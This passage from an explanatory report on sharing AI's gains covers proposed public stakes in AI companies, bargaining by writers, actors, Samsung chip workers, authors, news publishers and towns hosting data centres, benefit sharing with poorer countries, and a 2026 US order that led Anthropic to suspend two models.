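OpenAI had other things to gain from proposing the 5% stake. It made the proposal days after Washington delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. Mallaby suspected that OpenAI wanted to show investors it had the government's support before it went public. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations called the proposed stake "political insurance". If OpenAI got lighter regulation in return for its shares, the public would be giving up some protection, and nobody had measured how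 much that protection was worth.

### What each American would get

| Stake | Total value | Value per US resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |

The table assumes 340 million residents. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was $852 billion, so 5% of it would have been worth $42.6 billion, or $125 per resident. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders promises more than $1,000 a year, assuming a payout of 5% instead of 4%.

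That money would be hard to raise at first. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares and would depend on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. The fund would need $350 billion a year to pay out 5% of $7 trillion. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year in total. Until they can, the fund could pay out very little even if its shares were worth trillions.

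Paying fewer people would make each payment larger. Mallaby estimated that 5% of America's 12 biggest AI companies, counting Apple, would be worth a little under $20,000 for each citizen under 18. He thought even this would be too little to compensate someone whose career prospects AI had badly damaged.

### Should the owner also be the regulator?

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when strict regulation lowers the company's value. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%. The public fund would lose $5 billion, or about $15 per resident, if it held a 5% stake, and $50 billion, or about $147 per resident, if it held 50%. In the second case, people who were expecting a larger cheque might complain to commissioners. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the prospect of such losses might make the government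 less willing to impose or enforce safety rules.

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel gives some evidence of how a government behaves as an owner. After it took about 10% of the company in August 2025, the commerce secretary called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel's chips, according to a *New York Times* story that Mallaby described. Intel's share price had risen almost 400% by July 2026, though Axios noted that other chipmakers' shares had also risen. The calls may have been good for taxpayers and Intel but were less good for its rivals. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI alone would have a similar reason to favour it over Anthropic or Google, which is an argument for taking equal stakes in all of them.

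Supporters can reply that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so a safety rule that reduces profits costs the Treasury more than it would cost the holder of a 5% stake. Sanders would also give the shares to a commission, not to the agencies that regulate AI. The commission's mandate would be to promote public safety, workers' welfare and fair competition. But the mandate also includes the fund's financial solvency, so the commissioners would face the same conflict.

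The government could also separate money from control. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto factory closures and certain other decisions without needing a large stake. A similar share in an AI company could let it veto the release of dangerous models, while a fund with non-voting shares collected the dividends. Sanders would probably object to giving up voting rights. Wilkins and Tucker, in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), argue that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends", meaning benefits to democracy as well as to household finances.

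### Who bears the losses?

Opponents worry that taxpayers will lose money if the AI boom ends badly. This is a stronger objection to buying shares than to receiving them free. Zuckerman notes that economists warn the United States would have to borrow to create a wealth fund, because it already runs a deficit. If it borrowed $50 billion to buy shares that then lost half their value, taxpayers would still owe all $50 billion. Under Sanders's levy or OpenAI's offer, the government would pay nothing for the shares, so a fall in their price would reduce its gain but create no debt.

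Shares the government got for free could still become expensive if it later rescued a failing company to protect its stake. Sanders's bill would bar the fund from paying for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere, particularly if millions of voters relied on the dividends.

A fund of AI companies' shares would be risky, but it could also insure people against losing work to AI. If AI replaces many workers and makes its owners much richer, the fund would grow just when people needed it. If AI disappoints, the fund would shrink, but more people would still have their jobs. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept AI companies' profits low, which could easily happen if cheap open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones. A tax on all businesses' profits would then reach gains that the fund missed.

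### Would investment fall?

A tax on existing shares has little effect on past investment, since the companies have already built their models and data centres. It can still deter future investors, and Sanders's levy would apply to new companies as they grew. In the earlier example, investors put 10 into each of ten AI companies and only one succeeded, so it had to return 100 for them to break even. A 50% levy on its shares would raise that figure to 200, and a 5% levy would raise it to about 105.

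The threshold also gives companies a reason to avoid the levy. A start-up worth $4 billion with $199 million in sales could cost its owners $2 billion by selling another $1 million of AI services. Some companies would stop growing, sell to foreign buyers or try to divide the business. A levy that rose gradually with size would reduce this incentive but raise less money.

Critics interviewed by The Center Square argued that Sanders's bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and send business offshore. The bill would keep taxing a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. A company therefore couldn't avoid the tax by changing only its address, but the rule wouldn't cover a new company founded by researchers who left for London or Singapore.

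Ordinary taxes are the main alternative. Axios quoted the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston's reply to the 5% offer: "JUST. TAX. THEM." A profits tax doesn't require the government to own or vote any shares, and investors already know how to plan for one. But it raises nothing from a company that reports no profit, however valuable the company is. In Senate remarks quoted by Thomson Reuters, Sanders previewed his bill and called stock "far more valuable" than profits. That advantage is smaller under his own bill, because the fund can't sell its shares and so also has to wait for the companies to make money.

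The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, so shareholders would almost certainly challenge a 50% levy in court. Sanders calls the levy a tax, which governments may impose without compensation, but a tax that transfers half of a company's shares and votes is so unusual that the outcome is hard to predict.

### People outside the United States

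Sanders justifies the levy by saying that AI companies built their models on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from the "global tree of knowledge", this argument applies to people everywhere, but the bill would pay only Americans. If a $7 trillion fund were divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, each share would be worth about $850 and pay $34 a year at 4%. The same argument could therefore support paying each American $34 or $824 a year, depending on who counts as an owner of humanity's knowledge.

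A supporter might make the reasonable political argument that Congress is responsible to American voters and that a national fund is better than none. Other countries could tax the companies' local sales or negotiate for their own shares, but the poorest would be left with whatever their markets and bargaining power could get them. Congress could also set aside part of the payout for people abroad. Giving them 10% would reduce an American's yearly payment at 4% from $824 to $741 and send $28 billion a year overseas.

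### Why oil funds are different

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as proof that public wealth funds work. Zuckerman puts Norway's fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, about 19 times what Sanders's fund would hold per American. Alaska's fund has over $89 billion, or roughly $120,000 per resident.

The money for both funds came from oil under public land or the seabed. The public already had a strong claim to that oil, so the government didn't need to take half of an oil company to get a share. The oil also couldn't move to another country, and it produced revenue every year. An AI company's value, by contrast, depends largely on people who can resign and on investment that has to continue. Oil funds also turn a risky local resource into diverse investments. Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, while Sanders's would hold only shares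 in AI companies and could not sell them to buy anything else.

A large fund doesn't guarantee large payments to citizens either. Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, about the same as Sanders promises, though Alaska's fund holds six times as much money per person. The state spends much of what it withdraws from the fund on public services. Texas and New Mexico have mostly used their funds for education, according to Fortune (2026). People may benefit just as much from a good school as from a cheque, but they can't work out their own payment from the size of the fund alone.

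Alaska and Singapore also had time to build up their investments. Alaska created its fund in 1976 and made its first payment six years later. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, has had since the 1970s to develop professional management and audited annual reports. The investment strategist Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, doubted that an American AI fund could be ready quickly enough to help the first people to lose their jobs. A free transfer of shares could avoid the years of saving but would still need rules about who votes, who gets paid and who checks the accounts.

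### What had happened by December 2026

Neither proposal had produced a public stake in the leading AI companies by early December. Sanders's bill had not become law, and Roll Call had judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it. OpenAI had not announced a transfer of shares to the government. Axios had reported in July that such a deal would probably also need an act of Congress.

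Gifts to children had moved faster. Through Trump Accounts, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families and donors can add more. The accounts held more than $9 billion by 1 December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Trump Accounts explained*, reported that Musk and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would give two SpaceX shares to every active account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a founder of Anthropic would also make a large gift (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026).

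These gifts spread ownership of AI companies without a tax, a vote in Congress or a government shareholder. The donors decide how much to give and whether to give again. The children who receive two SpaceX shares will own a little of an AI company, but adults whose jobs are at risk will get nothing unless they have a child with an account.

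## What can workers, creators and local communities obtain by bargaining?

People whose jobs AI threatens can bargain for concessions rather than wait for companies to offer them. Workers can strike, authors can sue over books that a company has already copied, and towns can refuse to rezone land. Some of the agreements they have won limit how companies use AI, while others give people a share of the money. People can win one without the other, such as a limit that protects jobs but shares none of AI's profits, or a large bonus that comes with no say in what the company does.

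### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and its actors for 118. Both wanted limits on AI as well as better pay. They could withhold scripts and performances that no AI model could replace at the time.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won rules that stop studios from using AI to cut a writer's fee or credit. Without them, a studio could have generated a rough screenplay and paid a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. The 2023 terms, set out in WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026), treat a writer who receives such a screenplay as its first writer. A studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated, and it can't require them to use AI.

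None of this paid writers when their scripts were used to train a model. The union asked for such payments in 2026 and the studios refused, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). Under the new contract, which runs until May 2030, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the WGA's contract summary lists no minimum payment.

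The companies agreed to put about $280 million of new money into the writers' health fund, which was under strain because its costs had risen quickly while the industry offered fewer jobs. A union can push hard for only a few things at once, and the writers' union may have put keeping an existing benefit ahead of winning payment for AI training.

Actors also have to worry about *digital replicas*, computer-generated copies of their faces, bodies or voices. Since 2023, studios have needed an actor's consent to use a replica they made during a production and, in most cases, have had to pay the actor again, according to *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) by the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. But SAG-AFTRA also confirmed, in answers to members' questions, that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star can probably say no and keep the part, while an unknown actor may lose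 it.

The actors' 2026 contract goes further on pay. A studio that uses a replica it did not create must pay at least the daily rate for a live performer. It must also pay residuals, the payments actors receive when a studio reuses their work, if a live performance would have earned them. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) adds that, for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027, studios will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica.

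Another clause bars studios from using replicas during a strike when they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, a party's share depends on what it earns while talks continue. A studio that could keep filming with replicas would lose much less from a strike, so this clause protects the actors' leverage in any later negotiation, including over pay.

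The union got less on *synthetic performers*, AI-generated characters that don't copy any identifiable actor. The best known is Tilly Norwood. People in the industry expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would require a studio using a synthetic performer to pay a union fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. If a human cost 100 and a synthetic performer cost 20, the studio would pay 120 and save nothing. Two studio sources told TheWrap, in *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, that the tax was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

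A studio must show that a synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. The contract doesn't define the phrase. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage a human would have earned. Its chief negotiator expects the process to take about a month, which could be expensive for a production that has already booked its crew. RedShark News reported that union leaders think this will confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. Whether it does depends on how arbitrators interpret "significant" and "additional" as the technology improves.

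More than 91% of the actors who voted approved SAG-AFTRA's four-year contract with the studios, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. When a title does very well on streaming, the studios will pay a bonus fund an amount equal to 35% of the residuals that actors earn from it, up from 25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The studios were willing to share revenue from a hit whose audience they could count, but on licences for AI training they promised the actors only notice and a discussion, as they had promised the writers.

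### Samsung's chip workers

Workers at Samsung Electronics, the South Korean chipmaker, won a share of AI's profits in spring 2026. Data centres were buying memory chips faster than factories could make them, so a strike would have cost Samsung unusually large profits. An hour before a planned 18-day strike was due to begin, the union and the company agreed to put 10.5% of the chip business's earnings into a bonus pool with no upper limit, the Miami Herald reported. Samsung will pay these special bonuses in company shares for at least ten years, provided the chip division makes a profit of more than 200 trillion won (about $132 billion) a year until 2028, and 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035.

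Samsung's bonus agreement covered about 78,000 employees, a little over 60% of its workforce, and made them eligible for roughly $370,000 each in 2026. Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, traced part of the support for the agreement to SK hynix, a nearby rival chipmaker whose bonuses the year before had been more than three times as large as Samsung's. Samsung's engineers could cite those bonuses in bargaining and look for work at SK hynix if the talks failed.

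Other Samsung employees got much less. Financial News (2026) estimated that staff who make phones and home appliances would receive about 6 million won ($4,000) each, while staff in the chip business's loss-making units would receive about 27 times as much. A smaller union that represents consumer-electronics workers asked a court to block the deal.

Jung (2026) reported in *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* that subcontractors and irregular workers saw little direct benefit. The head of South Korea's Minimum Wage Commission said that cleaners and maintenance workers at partner firms had also contributed to the profits. A chip industry official asked how anyone could calculate what percentage of the profits came from each supplier, including furniture suppliers. Like the replaceable workers in the Shapley example, the cleaners gained no leverage from their contribution,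 because Samsung could hire other cleaners.

The bonuses didn't necessarily make the cleaners worse off, since most of the money would otherwise have belonged to shareholders. South Korea also taxes very large salaries at a higher rate than company profits, so some of the bonus money reaches the public. Several experts at a government forum wanted to spend the extra tax revenue from the chip boom on AI training and stronger safety nets, which could reach people without a union.

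Samsung's deal encouraged other unions to ask for more. By July, workers at the carmaker Hyundai had held a three-day partial strike to demand up to 30% of profits, and employees of the messaging company Kakao had struck for up to 15%, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korean unions push for higher payouts after Samsung's US$400,000 bonus* (2026). The industry minister then objected that shareholders bear the risks but had no part in the debate, and said the government was discussing a law to require shareholder approval for such bonuses. Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, also reported that some shareholders had filed police complaints against the heads of both chipmakers. One of the country's two main union federations replied that negotiating over the fruits of labour is among a union's most basic roles.

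In September, SK hynix's production workers voted to take half of their bonuses in cash and half in shares. Only 57% of voters were in favour (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). Shares let workers gain if the AI boom continues, but if it ends, they could lose their savings and jobs at the same time.

### How many workers can bargain like this?

In 2024, only 9.9% of employees in the United States belonged to unions, and 5.9% in the private sector. In South Korea, about 13% did. But membership can understate a union's reach. In France only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but union agreements cover nearly all employees because the law extends them to whole industries. Worldwide, more than half of all workers have informal jobs, usually with no written contract and no union.

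The effect of unions on AI adoption and pay is hard to measure because unionised firms tend to be older and larger than others. In 2023 the economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely than others to use robots and data analytics. That counts against the fear that bargaining keeps new technology out. But their data predate the spread of chatbots, and a workplace can adopt more technology without its workers sharing in the gains.

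The researchers and engineers who build AI have leverage without a union, because companies compete to hire them. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites this as evidence that such workers can influence how others use their technology, but also notes signs that they have resisted military work less in recent years. After the protest, Google published a promise not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025, and the employees had no contract that would have let them object.

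### Why one writer's work earns so little

A striking worker withholds labour that the employer still needs, but an AI company may already have a copy of a writer's work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from an old problem in economics. A journalist may spend months on an investigation that anyone can then copy for almost nothing. Competition pushes the price of a product towards the cost of supplying one more unit, so the price of information falls towards zero, however much it cost to produce.

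Copyright and secrecy have kept the price of some information above zero. Extracting anything valuable from a large number of documents also used to take people a long time, but AI removes much of that difficulty. A model can take the facts from a million articles and restate them in words that copyright doesn't protect. Vincent and colleagues expect most of the benefit to go to firms that can afford to exploit public information on a large scale. They also expect people to publish less or keep more of what they know secret.

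A made-up example shows how joint bargaining could raise writers' pay. Suppose 1,000 science writers cover similar subjects, and a model trained on all their work earns its developer $10 million more than a model trained on none of it. Leaving out any one writer costs the developer only $10, because the other 999 cover the same ground. If the writers negotiate separately, each can get at most $10, or $10,000 in total. If they negotiate together, the developer could lose the full $10 million, and splitting that sum equally between the developer and the group would give each writer $5,000.

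Vincent and colleagues want *data intermediaries* to do this negotiating. An intermediary would hold the rights to many people's work and bargain with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. It would need ways to estimate how much the work improves a model and to stop companies from simply taking it from the web.

It would also need legal protection. Employees can usually bargain together, but the law treats a freelance writer as a small business, and businesses that agree on a price may be breaking antitrust law. The paper therefore proposes that regulators adopt a *safe harbor*, a rule stating that joint ventures of this kind are legal. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that organised workers could form a "labor cartel", which would also be unhealthy for markets. For example, an intermediary that controlled nearly all of a country's medical scans could overcharge every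 hospital that wanted an AI tool.

The position paper doesn't estimate how much creators would receive. The $5,000 in the example depends on the developer having nowhere else to get similar writing. If another 1,000 science writers stayed outside the group and sold their work cheaply, the first 1,000 would again get a few dollars each.

### The authors' settlement

A class action can also turn many small claims into one large one. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. The default for most trade books was an equal split between author and publisher, which would leave the author about $1,500.

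The authors' leverage came from the damages a court could have awarded. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic's investors valued the company at $183 billion that month. Few authors could have afforded to sue alone, but the judge had allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

Anthropic paid for pirating books, not for training on them. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Many of the more than seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded were duplicates or fell outside the class, which included only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Many foreign authors never register. The authors who qualified got a single payment and no claim on Claude's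 later revenue.

That ruling also weakens authors in future negotiations. If a company can legally train on a book after buying a copy for $20, it could buy all 482,000 for less than $10 million and has little reason to pay $3,000 for a licence. But other courts may decide differently. In October 2026 the writers' union joined two briefs supporting the *New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the WGA. A win for the newspaper would strengthen the bargaining position of creators whose work AI companies want.

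Some AI companies already pay for licences. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins gave some non-fiction authors the choice of letting an AI company train on their books for three years in return for $2,500 per book, half of a $5,000 fee. Musicians have an advantage over authors because they have long licensed their work through collecting societies, which resemble the intermediaries that Vincent and colleagues propose. Sweden's STIM introduced a licence for AI companies in September 2025 that includes a share of their revenue. Germany's GEMA has asked for 30% of an AI service's net income, and in November 2025 it won a case in Munich over OpenAI's use of song lyrics. Unlike a flat fee, a share of revenue grows if AI music becomes a large business.

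### Australia's news code

Australia has tried making companies negotiate. In 2021 its parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code after the competition regulator found that news publishers had too little bargaining power with Google and Facebook.

The process starts when the Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, *designates* a platform. A registered news business can then notify the platform that it wants to bargain, either alone or with other publishers, without breaking competition law. Both sides must negotiate in good faith, with a mediator if necessary. If they can't agree on payment within about three months, the dispute can go to arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides.

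The code uses *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits one figure and the arbitrators must choose between them. They can adjust an offer only if both offers would seriously harm Australian news or consumers. Suppose a publisher asks for 60, the platform offers 10, and the arbitrators think 30 would be fair. Ordinary arbitrators might choose a figure near the middle, such as 35, so both sides would have a reason to exaggerate. Under the code the arbitrators would choose 10, because it is closer to 30 than 60 is. The publisher would have won by asking for 45. Each side therefore has a reason to make a moderate offer, and often to settle before the arbitrators decide. But a small publisher that can't afford to lose may ask for much less than a fair price, and the platform knows far more than the publisher about what news is worth to it.

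Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia for about a week in February 2021. The government then amended the code so that the Treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before designating it. Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals without being designated. Rod Sims, who had led the competition regulator, put the value of the deals at more than A$200 million a year. The terms were confidential, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the money paid for journalism.

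The largest publishers got deals quickly, while Facebook refused to negotiate with SBS, a public broadcaster, or The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Small regional newspapers did better when they bargained together through their trade association, Country Press Australia, which reached agreements with both Google and Facebook.

In March 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian news publishers, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. The Treasurer could have designated Meta, which would have exposed it to arbitration over what it paid for news. But arbitration can set a fair price only if the company keeps carrying news, and Meta could have removed it altogether, as it had done in Canada the year before in response to a similar law.

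In December 2024 the government announced a way around this, the News Bargaining Incentive. Large platforms would owe a charge whether or not they carried news, so removing news would no longer save them money. They could reduce the charge by paying publishers. A government could apply the same design to AI companies by charging them on chatbot revenue and reducing the charge if they paid creators, whatever the courts decide about fair use.

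### Towns and data centres

Communities can withhold land, water and tax breaks. By August 2026, opposition to data centres had spread so widely in the United States that both Bernie Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called for a halt to new ones. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), an essay by a British member of parliament, attributes the opposition to voters asking "What's in it for me?"

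Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, was promised about $14 million by the developer of a data centre it had first rejected. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning land for the data centre, which OpenAI and Oracle would use. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Facing a long lawsuit, the township had much less power to refuse than the vote suggested, and it settled within weeks. It let the project go ahead, and the developer promised $8 million for fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for a community fund. The total was about 0.2% of the project's reported cost of $7 billion.

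In August 2025 the council of Tucson, a much larger city in Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex land for a data centre called Project Blue, which was to use the city's recycled water, and it kept to that decision. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with a design that uses air for most of its cooling. The refusal protected the city's water, but Tucson lost the tax revenue and the control over the site that annexation would have brought.

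Refusals in one place may improve the terms offered in another. Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. The following January it promised not to ask for local property-tax breaks and to pay electricity rates that cover the cost of serving its data centres. The promise applies even to towns that never threatened to refuse, but they can't enforce it.

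Permanent jobs are usually a small part of what a town gains from a data centre. A typical one in Virginia employs about 50 people full-time once it opens, compared with about 1,500 at the busiest point of construction, according to a 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission. The main local benefit is tax revenue, so a town that grants a long tax holiday in return for jobs may be giving up most of what it could have gained.

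Electricity prices are harder for a town to negotiate because customers across a whole region share the costs. If a utility spends $100 million on power lines for a data centre that then uses half the expected electricity, other customers may have to cover the shortfall. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator required new large data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The terms came largely from a settlement between the utility, consumer advocates and the regulator's staff. Technology companies opposed the settlement. Requests for power in the area later fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, probably because many developers had been reserving power they weren't sure they would need.

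There is little evidence yet on whether developers keep their promises, since many of the data centres are still under construction. Saline's terms are in a court order, so a judge can enforce them. An older deal near Caledonia shows why enforceable terms matter. In 2017 the electronics company Foxconn promised Wisconsin 13,000 jobs at a new factory, but by 2021 it had cut the target to 1,454. Wisconsin had tied its tax credits to jobs and investment, so it could reduce them from $2.85 billion to $80 million. Local governments had already spent heavily on land and roads, and they couldn't recover that money by withholding credits. Microsoft later bought part of the site for data centres.

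National governments can ask for more than towns can. Byrne notes that 315 data-centre projects had applied to connect to Britain's electricity grid, and that Microsoft had been offered connection dates as late as 2033. He proposes that a national fund receive a share of the private value that public infrastructure, money or data helps create. A company that would otherwise wait seven years for power might pay a great deal to get it in two, although moving it up the queue would delay another applicant.

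### Relocation, synthetic data and small developers

A company can often avoid a deal by going elsewhere, as Project Blue's developer did. Neighbouring towns could agree on minimum terms, just as the science writers could agree on a price, or a state could set the terms for all of them. Neither would help if another state suited the company equally well. But companies in a hurry need spare electricity, which few places have.

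AI developers can also replace some human writing with *synthetic data*, text that AI models produce for training. In 2024, researchers led by Ilia Shumailov showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, losing rare information first. Other researchers then found that developers can largely prevent this by keeping the original human data in the mix. A company with a large archive can therefore add synthetic text instead of paying for more human writing of the same kind. But it can't generate an accurate account of yesterday's election or the results of an experiment nobody has run, so journalists and scientists with new information will probably keep more leverage than people whose work resembles what companies already have.

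High licence fees may protect the largest AI companies from competition. A flat fee of $100 million is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A fee of 1% of revenue would cost the start-up $1 million. Vincent and colleagues go further and suggest a shared pool of data that everyone except the market leaders could use freely. The intermediary would have to stop a market leader from getting the same data by buying one of the start-ups.

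## What can countries without leading AI companies obtain by bargaining?

Towns and unions bargain mainly with companies, but most countries that want advanced AI also have to bargain with a foreign government that can withhold it, because nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. If Kenya wants to buy an American company's newest model, the US government can block the sale even if the company agrees to it. Kenya can pay the company, but it also needs to give the US government a reason to allow the sale.

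### Why the United States or China might share

Dennis and colleagues make a charitable case for sharing AI's benefits abroad, which is that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and AI could improve their health care, schools and farms. Sharing also has a commercial case, because people buy more as they become richer. If the American government pays for digital infrastructure in Africa, American companies may win customers who would otherwise go to Chinese rivals.

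Countries that lead in AI can also gain diplomatic support by sharing its benefits. The United States could not restrict China's supply of advanced chips on its own, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also make the chips or the equipment for making them. China promised poorer countries help with AI infrastructure in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes "shared benefits" among its three basic principles.

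A share of the benefits might persuade other countries to accept safety rules. Suppose a rule would cost a country 5 a year in lost business and prevent harm worth 20 worldwide, but only 1 of that 20 within the country itself. Without an incentive, the country would ignore the rule. If the leading countries offered AI access worth 6 a year to any country that complied, it would lose 5 but gain 7, counting the access and the harm avoided. The leading countries would also gain if providing the access cost them less than the harm they avoided.

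Sharing could also reduce the pressure to race, though sharing technology that helps a country compete could increase it. Suppose that winning a race to build advanced AI is worth 100, competing costs 15, and a country that is behind has a 10% chance of winning. It expects to lose 5 by competing, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises its chance to 25%, it expects to gain 10 and joins the race. It would then stay out in return for a payment of 12, provided it believed the leader would pay. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which shared technology makes a race more likely for this reason.

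Recipient countries often want *technological self-determination*, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own people's needs, without undue outside control. Dennis and colleagues connect this aim mainly with sharing development resources, such as chips and training, which serves it better than the other kinds of sharing do.

| What the leading country shares | Growth in the recipient country | Self-determination | Cooperation on safety and foreign policy |
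|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Slow, because chips also need electricity and skilled staff | Strong, because the country can build its own systems | Mixed, because the recipient may become a rival |
| Access to finished models | Fast for people who are already online | Weak, unless the country can download the model | Strong, because the provider can set conditions |
| Money | Flexible, since it can also pay for schools or power lines | Depends on what the country buys | Strong if paid every year, weak if paid once |

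The last two columns often conflict. A leading country can use access to reward good behaviour only because it can also withdraw that access, which is what the recipient fears. Conditions on access could even leave a country less independent than it was before the deal, for example if it promised to use only the provider's cloud services or not to build competing models.

### Five obstacles

Dennis and colleagues identify five obstacles to benefit sharing. It may be unnecessary, impractical, dangerous, contrary to the leading countries' other aims, or a means of coercion.

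The main argument that bargaining is unnecessary is that AI already spreads quickly. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and developers in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan because it wanted customers in a large market where rivals were also making free offers.

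But heavy use can cost a lot relative to local incomes. At early 2025 prices, sending a million tokens (short pieces of text) to a leading Claude model and getting a million back cost $18, about 9% of a month's income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Models of that quality have since become much cheaper, so the price barrier is probably temporary, but other barriers will last longer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that poorer countries also need internet access, education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7 group of rich democracies, adds that outside providers largely fail to meet these countries' development needs.

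Markets can therefore do a great deal for a student in Mumbai with a good phone, but much less for a farmer without a signal. They also don't give either person's government a share of the profits. Windfall Trust notes that these problems would remain even if AI could do nearly every job. Lower-income countries wouldn't need anyone to invent new capabilities, but they would still need guaranteed access and a share of the wealth.

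Governments may find it impractical to share generously because their own voters have to pay for it. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 did. Recipients would have good reason to doubt a larger promise to share the benefits of AI. A government that kept its promise might still waste the money by sending chips to a country without enough electricity to run them.

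Leading countries are also likely to become less willing to share AI as it becomes more important to their security. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described advanced models, chips and data centres as new tools of American influence, even over allies. Other countries may therefore be able to get the best terms now, but they do not yet know what they need.

Coercion could work in two ways. A leading country could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also supply a model on good terms, wait until ministries and hospitals relied on it, and then threaten to withdraw it. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a country and an open model is worth 80. At first, the American supplier can charge at most 20 more than the open model costs. If the country then builds its public services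 around the American model, and switching would cost 40 in the first year, the supplier can charge up to 60 more than the cost of the open model that year.

### How access disappeared in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers.

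Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law requiring a fair and open process. The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

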